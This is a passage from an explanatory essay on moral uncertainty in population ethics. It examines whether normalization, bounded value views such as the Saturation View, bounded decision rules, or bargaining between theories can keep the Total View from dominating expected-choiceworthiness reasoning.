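The same problem affects utilitarianism and prioritarianism. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a drug would give two people of the same age nine more years each, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. Both theories agree that saving both people is twice as good as saving one. Saving one 16-year-old is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. Saving one 64-year-old is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only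 about 0.54 to the prioritarian. The exchange rate between the theories is therefore 9 to 1 at age 16 and about 16.5 to 1 at age 64.

By contrast, the exchange rate between Presentism and the Total View is the same no matter which existing people one uses to match them or how many existing people there are. So the 99-to-1 estimate has a much firmer basis than any corresponding estimate for the Average View.

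### Should every theory have an equal say?

Normalization is attractive because it prevents a theory from dominating merely by assigning large numbers to options. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued that variance normalization is the best way to give theories with equal credence an equal say. They measure a theory's say by how far its values are from those of a flat theory, on which all options are equally good. With finitely many options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, so giving theories an equal say means giving them equal variance.

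Range normalization does worse by this standard because it depends only on the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved, and 1 percent in an absolutist theory that puts lying in its worst category. Range normalization over all possible options makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so it implies that she shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family. Variance normalization reduces the absolutist theory's influence because that theory puts most options at one extreme or the other.

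But MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only for theories that are truly incomparable. They note that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, so if more is at stake on one theory, the calculation should reflect that. They also show that normalization can misrepresent the stakes. Suppose someone who values only human welfare comes to value animal welfare too. The possible outcomes are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals, each worth half as much as a human. The last world is now worth 500 instead of 100. Range normalization shrinks this back to 100, which reduces the value of the 100 humans from 100 to 20, even though the person's view of humans hasn't changed. Similarly, someone who moves from presentism to the Total View has no evident reason to think that existing people matter less than before.

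Baker (2024) presses this point in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* with the example of a person whose credence is evenly split between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what the affluent owe to people in poverty and Dudeism, a self-styled religion that is based on a character in *The Big Lebowski* and mainly teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should devote much more time and money to helping others than to bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalization gives the two outlooks equal influence.

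Baker concludes that normalization makes decisions entirely insensitive to intuitive differences in stakes. That is true when normalization covers only two options. If it covers a wide range of possible choices, a theory can still have more influence on the choices that matter most according to that theory, so the Total View could have a large influence on decisions about extinction and very little on most others. But no version allows one theory to have higher stakes than another overall, which the Singer case seems to require. MacAskill and colleagues could reply that Singer's view and Dudeism are comparable, and so shouldn't be normalized. This reply is reasonable, but it means that normalization can't protect presentism from the Total View, since those two are among the easiest theories to compare.

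Gustafsson has an objection to normalization that applies even to incomparable theories. With two options and two theories, both kinds of normalization always favour the more credible theory, as My Favourite Theory does. In his case where a new argument is expected, they therefore lead to the same plan as My Favourite Theory, and that plan is worse in expectation on both moral theories.

A defender could normalize over more options than those now available, but Gustafsson finds problems with each way of doing this. The Total View has no best or worst possible option, so range normalization over all possible options is undefined. Variance normalization needs a probability distribution over possible options, and he sees no good reason to adopt any particular one. Normalizing over all the plans that were open at the start avoids the bad plan, but it makes what one should do now depend on options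 that are no longer available.

EMV avoids the bad plan without any of this, as long as the exchange rates stay the same throughout. Gustafsson thinks it may be the best approach for this reason, even if the rates are somewhat arbitrary. This gives Greaves and Ord an independent reason to insist on a fixed scale. That reason doesn't help decide whether to match the Average View and the Total View at 10 billion people or at 110 billion, because either rate, if kept constant, would avoid the bad plan.

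## Can bounded value or another decision rule prevent the takeover?

The takeover requires a theory whose stakes grow without limit and a decision rule that counts those stakes in full. One way to resist it is to argue that the value of a world has an upper bound, however many people live in it. Another is to allow unlimited moral value but bound how much it counts in the decision rule, so that enormous values count for little more than large ones. The same flattening curve can express both proposals, so they are easy to confuse. A bound on value is a claim about which worlds are better, and an uncertain person will have only some credence in it, whereas a bound in the decision rule applies to every theory that person takes seriously, including the Total View.

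### A ceiling on value

*The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by William MacAskill, proposes a bounded axiology he developed with Christian Tarsney. It starts from the intuition that a world with many different kinds of excellent lives is better than one with the same number of copies of the single best life. All possible kinds of experience can be pictured on a map, with similar ones close together. Each good experience adds value to its own region of the map, but adds less if there are already many like it. The value of each region is limited, and the limits add up to a finite total, so the value of the whole world has a ceiling. By default, bad experiences work the same way, which gives value a floor.

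MacAskill illustrates this with a map of nine regions, where a region with total welfare x is worth x/(x + 1). No world can be worth more than 9. A world of copies can't be worth more than 6, because each kind of experience adds welfare only to its own region and the adjacent ones. Barely good experiences add welfare to only one region, so no number of them can be worth more than 1. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

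Bounding value also limits the effect of small probabilities. If value always lies between V_min and V_max, an outcome with probability p can change expected value by at most p(V_max − V_min). In the toy model, a one-in-a-million chance can change it by at most 0.000018.

The floor leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. If the world already contains enough suffering of some kind, the view can favor adding a vast amount more of it to create one barely good life. Without the floor, tiny probabilities of enormous suffering would again dominate expected value. MacAskill considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

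Baker replies that boundedness protects only people who have no credence in any unbounded theory, so finding the Saturation View attractive is not enough to prevent the takeover. In Greaves and Ord's argument, the Saturation View is another capped rival, like Hurka's views, so the Total View outweighs it in a large enough population.

Some decision theorists argue that a rational person's utility function must be bounded. If a moral theory is a proposal about which utility function to adopt, this would rule out unbounded theories. Baker replies that it seems perfectly rational to value each extra happy day as much as the last, and that we can't be certain it isn't. Bradley Monton similarly argues that when a decision might benefit orphans, the well-being of each additional orphan matters just as much as that of the others. Some credence in Monton's claim is enough for the problem to arise.

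Another option is to leave out theories that one knows to be false, even if one's credence in them isn't quite zero. Baker doubts that anyone knows every high-stakes theory to be false. It would be strange to claim to know this about the Total View, given that all its rivals have serious problems too.

MacAskill's draft describes what follows if the Saturation View is true, but doesn't consider someone who also has credence in the Total View. One can also object that the Saturation View makes the value of a new life depend on distant people whom nobody can observe. That is a reason to have less credence in the Saturation View, but it isn't relevant to Baker's point.

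### How much a bounded view counts for

Baker's reply leaves open how large a population the takeover requires, which again depends on the choice of a common unit. Suppose a bounded view values n good lives at 10¹² × n/(n + 10¹²) life-units, with a ceiling of 10¹². The first life is then worth almost exactly one unit, and a future of 10¹⁶ lives almost the full 10¹². Suppose also that someone has 1 percent credence in the Total View and 99 percent in this bounded view.

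If the two views assign the same value to the first life, the Total View contributes 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁴ to the expected value of the whole future, about 100 times as much as the bounded view, which contributes just under 10¹². But if they assign the same value to the whole future, the Total View contributes only 1 percent of its expected value.

This affects, for example, the choice between a guaranteed future of 10¹⁵ lives and a gamble that leads either to 10¹⁶ lives or to extinction.

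| Where the views agree | Chance of 10¹⁶ lives needed to prefer the gamble |
|---|---|
| On the first life | 10.9 percent |
| On the whole future of 10¹⁶ lives | 99.0 percent |

Someone who accepted only the Total View would require a 10 percent chance, and someone who accepted only the bounded view would require 99.9 percent. So the person acts almost like a totalist under one way of matching the views, and almost like someone who accepts only the bounded view under the other.

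Forethought's 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia* argues against matching views on the best future humanity could achieve, because the result would depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight, for choices of a known size, to less than a billionth of what it had been. In the example above, learning that the future could hold 10²⁰ lives instead of 10¹⁶ would make each life count 10,000 times less on the Total View. This seems a good reason to reject the method, though it doesn't show that matching on the first life is correct.

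The essay also compares three views with equal credence: one unbounded, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling. A safe option probably leads to a pleasant but small utopia. A more ambitious one has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst future. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, the safe option scores about 0.5 and the ambitious one about −333, because on the ceiling-only view the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If instead suffering is equally bad on the unbounded and ceiling-only views, and the best future is equally good on the two views with a ceiling, the ambitious option wins by about 1,667 to 167.

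Forethought avoids strong conclusions about which method of comparison is right, but argues that on the more plausible methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded one. This supports Baker. An unbounded view can still determine the choice even when most of one's credence is in a bounded view.

In practice, a bounded view may largely agree with the Total View. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is full of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the bounded value function is nearly linear, so it ranks humanity's options much as the Total View does. MacAskill likewise suggests that the Saturation View would be close to the Total View until there were huge numbers of very similar experiences. The bound could instead apply to the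 difference humanity makes, but such views can prefer one gamble to another that is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness and more likely to reach some.

### Large background populations

The Average View also ranks small additions to a large population much as a critical-level view does. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) proves a general version of this result that covers variable value views too. It holds when the background population (the people or animals the choice doesn't affect) is large enough.

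Such a population could be very large if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces this to about 10¹³, a thousand times the number of people alive now. If all vertebrates count equally, the total is above 10²⁰.

They then calculate how much the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future. In their example, 10¹⁰ present people have an average welfare of 1, the 10¹⁷ possible future people would have 2, the background population averages 0, and the risk is 50 percent. For a one-in-a-billion reduction in that risk, their results imply the following limits:

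| Theory | Background population | Largest worthwhile sacrifice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average View | None | 0.000000002 |
| Average View | 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| Average View | 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Critical level of 0 | Any | 0.02 |

With the largest background population, the Average View, like the Total View, implies that everyone should give up 2 percent of their lifetime welfare.

This result concerns how the Average View ranks options and the ratios between value differences within that view, not how large its stakes are compared with the Total View's. In the same example, the future generations raise the average by about 1 with no background population, but by only 0.002 with a background population of 10²⁰. On the Total View, they add 2 × 10¹⁷ either way. At a fixed exchange rate between the views, the Average View therefore loses influence as the background population grows, even though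 it comes to agree with the Total View.

The Average View won't always agree with the Total View. If the background consisted mainly of alien civilizations with an average welfare of 3, the Average View would count a human future at level 2 as a loss. The result also requires a background population much larger than the future at stake. In the takeover argument, the future grows while everything else stays fixed, so the value the Average View assigns to it remains capped.

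### A ceiling in the decision rule

If bounded theories don't stop the takeover, a bounded decision rule might. Baker considers converting every theory's moral values into utilities before averaging them, with the function

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100),

which is nearly a straight line for small x and levels off at 100 and −100. The curve represents aversion to risk when much good is at stake. It doesn't imply that additional lives matter less.

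In Baker's example, someone has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and one in 100,000 in a fanatical one.

| Option | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | EMV | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5.00 |

B has the higher EMV, although the person is almost certain that A is better. The bounded rule favours A, and would still do so if the million were infinite. This is an advantage, because an option has no defined EMV if it is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another.

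The rule would also restrain theories with much more credence than this. With these payoffs, the fanatical theory needs a credence of almost 5 percent to prevail, however high its stakes are. But that threshold depends on the ceiling, and if we replace 100 with 10,000 in the function, 0.05 percent is enough. A ceiling low enough to stop the Total View at 1 percent credence therefore needs a justification beyond the wish to stop it.

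Baker mainly objects that a ceiling hides large differences in stakes. Suppose option A is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49 percent credence and nothing on its rival, while option B is worth nothing on the first theory and 10,000 on the rival, which has 51 percent credence. Intuitively one should choose A, which has an EMV of 49,000 against 5,100 for B. But 100,000 and 10,000 both become utilities of almost exactly 100, so the bounded rule ranks B above A, by 51 to 49. A higher ceiling would fix this case, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

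Baker also points out that a person can be unsure whether the bounded rule is correct. If they average the verdicts of the bounded and unbounded rules, the unbounded rule can dominate because the stakes are far larger under it. The takeover then happens among decision rules instead of moral theories. One could reply that people should follow the correct decision rule even if they are unsure which one it is, a possibility Baker leaves open. This reply is in tension with rejecting the same claim about moral theories, but EMV's defenders need a similar reply, since one can also doubt EMV. So the objection from uncertainty about decision rules seems weaker than the one about hidden stakes.

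Other kinds of risk aversion don't help much. Lara Buchak's theory gives less weight to small probabilities of good outcomes, but unless that weight reaches zero, a good enough outcome still determines the choice. If the weight reaches zero, a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of one penny is as good as a guaranteed penny. In any case, a rule that ignores only tiny probabilities would not exclude a theory in which we have 1 percent credence.

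### Insurance or Pascal's Mugging?

The strongest reason to want such a rule may be what EMV implies about lives barely worth living. Greaves and Ord define the Effective Repugnant Conclusion as the claim that, for any population of people with excellent lives, an uncertain person should rank some population with lives barely worth living above it. Suppose someone has 1 percent credence in the Total View and 99 percent in the Average View, with the two views' value scales matched at a population of 10 billion. Under EMV, they should prefer about 99 trillion people at welfare level 1 to 10 billion people at level 100, although they are 99 percent sure that this is worse.

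EMV doesn't always imply the Repugnant Conclusion, because a person's effective critical level may be above zero. It does imply a weak form, in which the lives in the larger population are barely above that level. Greaves and Ord admit that this is little comfort, because the two conclusions are nearly the same if the level is close to zero, and a high level causes other problems.

They do argue that the effective version is more plausible than Parfit's original. On most theories that rank the smaller population higher, the difference in value between the two is modest, whereas on the Total View it is enormous. So a person might have good reason to act as if the larger population were better, even if it is worse. The Average View and variable value views also have trouble avoiding repugnance. Tarsney and Thomas show that, given a suitable background population, these views imply that adding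 many barely worthwhile lives is better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones.

Greaves and Ord compare the conclusion with Pascal's Mugging, a case from Nick Bostrom, to assess whether it refutes EMV. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite amount of utility you name. If you give the promise any fixed credence above zero, you can name an amount large enough that handing over the wallet has higher expected utility than keeping it. This is the standard example of fanaticism, letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do. Yet few people would stop insuring their homes because of this case, although the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1 percent.

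Greaves and Ord think their cases of added people, extinction and space settlement are more like insurance, because their minimum of 1 percent credence in the Total View and its relatives is far from tiny and the recommendations overturn only mild preferences. The Effective Repugnant Conclusion, even in its weak form, is more like the mugging, since it follows from any credence above zero and strikes most people as repugnant. They suggest responding to it by changing EMV only for extreme combinations of low probability and high stakes, which would probably leave their main results intact.

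This contrast is less clear for Greaves and Ord's own extinction example, where the sacrifice reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000. With 1 percent credence in the Total View, the chance that the view is true and the sacrifice prevents extinction is one in 10 million. That is much higher than the probability the mugger's claim deserves, but much lower than the chance of a house fire. Greaves and Ord don't specify where the limited change begins to apply, so it is unclear whether it would affect this case.

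They also concede that someone might reject EMV because of the takeover itself, without appealing to repugnant conclusions. They say this "does not seem unreasonable" and that they haven't argued against it. Their results even strengthen this objection. Excluding theories with infinite stakes won't prevent overpowering, because all the stakes in their examples are finite, and reasonable credences in the Total View aren't low enough to prevent it either.

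### Bargaining between theories

A critic who rejects EMV needs another decision rule. My Favourite Theory isn't fanatical, but it ignores every theory except the most credible one. Baker also mentions a parliamentary approach developed by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord. One imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates debate and bargain, and one does what they decide. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a related approach based on bargaining theory.

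Suppose 1 percent of the delegates represent the Total View and the rest represent presentism. In a single majority vote, the presentists would reject the sacrifice however many future people were at stake. If delegates could trade votes across many decisions, those representing the Total View might concede every other issue in return for some protection against extinction.

A standard model from bargaining theory, the Nash solution, shows why large numbers no longer dominate. Each theory's gain, compared with what happens if no agreement is reached, is raised to the power of its credence, and the best agreement is the one with the highest product. Let x be the share of a budget that goes to preventing extinction, with the rest going to present people, and suppose that each theory's gain is proportional to its share. If nobody gets anything without an agreement, the best agreement maximizes

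x^0.01 × (1 − x)^0.99,

which gives x = 0.01. Making the future a million times larger multiplies every possible product by the same factor, so the Total View still gets 1 percent of the budget. Under EMV, it would get the whole budget as soon as its stakes were more than 99 times those of presentism.

This model needs no exchange rate between theories, but it has the fault Baker finds in normalization. Someone evenly split between Singer's view and Dudeism would give half the budget to each, no matter how much more was at stake on Singer's view. The outcome also depends on what happens if no agreement is reached. If the whole budget would then go to present people, no agreement could be better according to presentism, so the Total View gets nothing.
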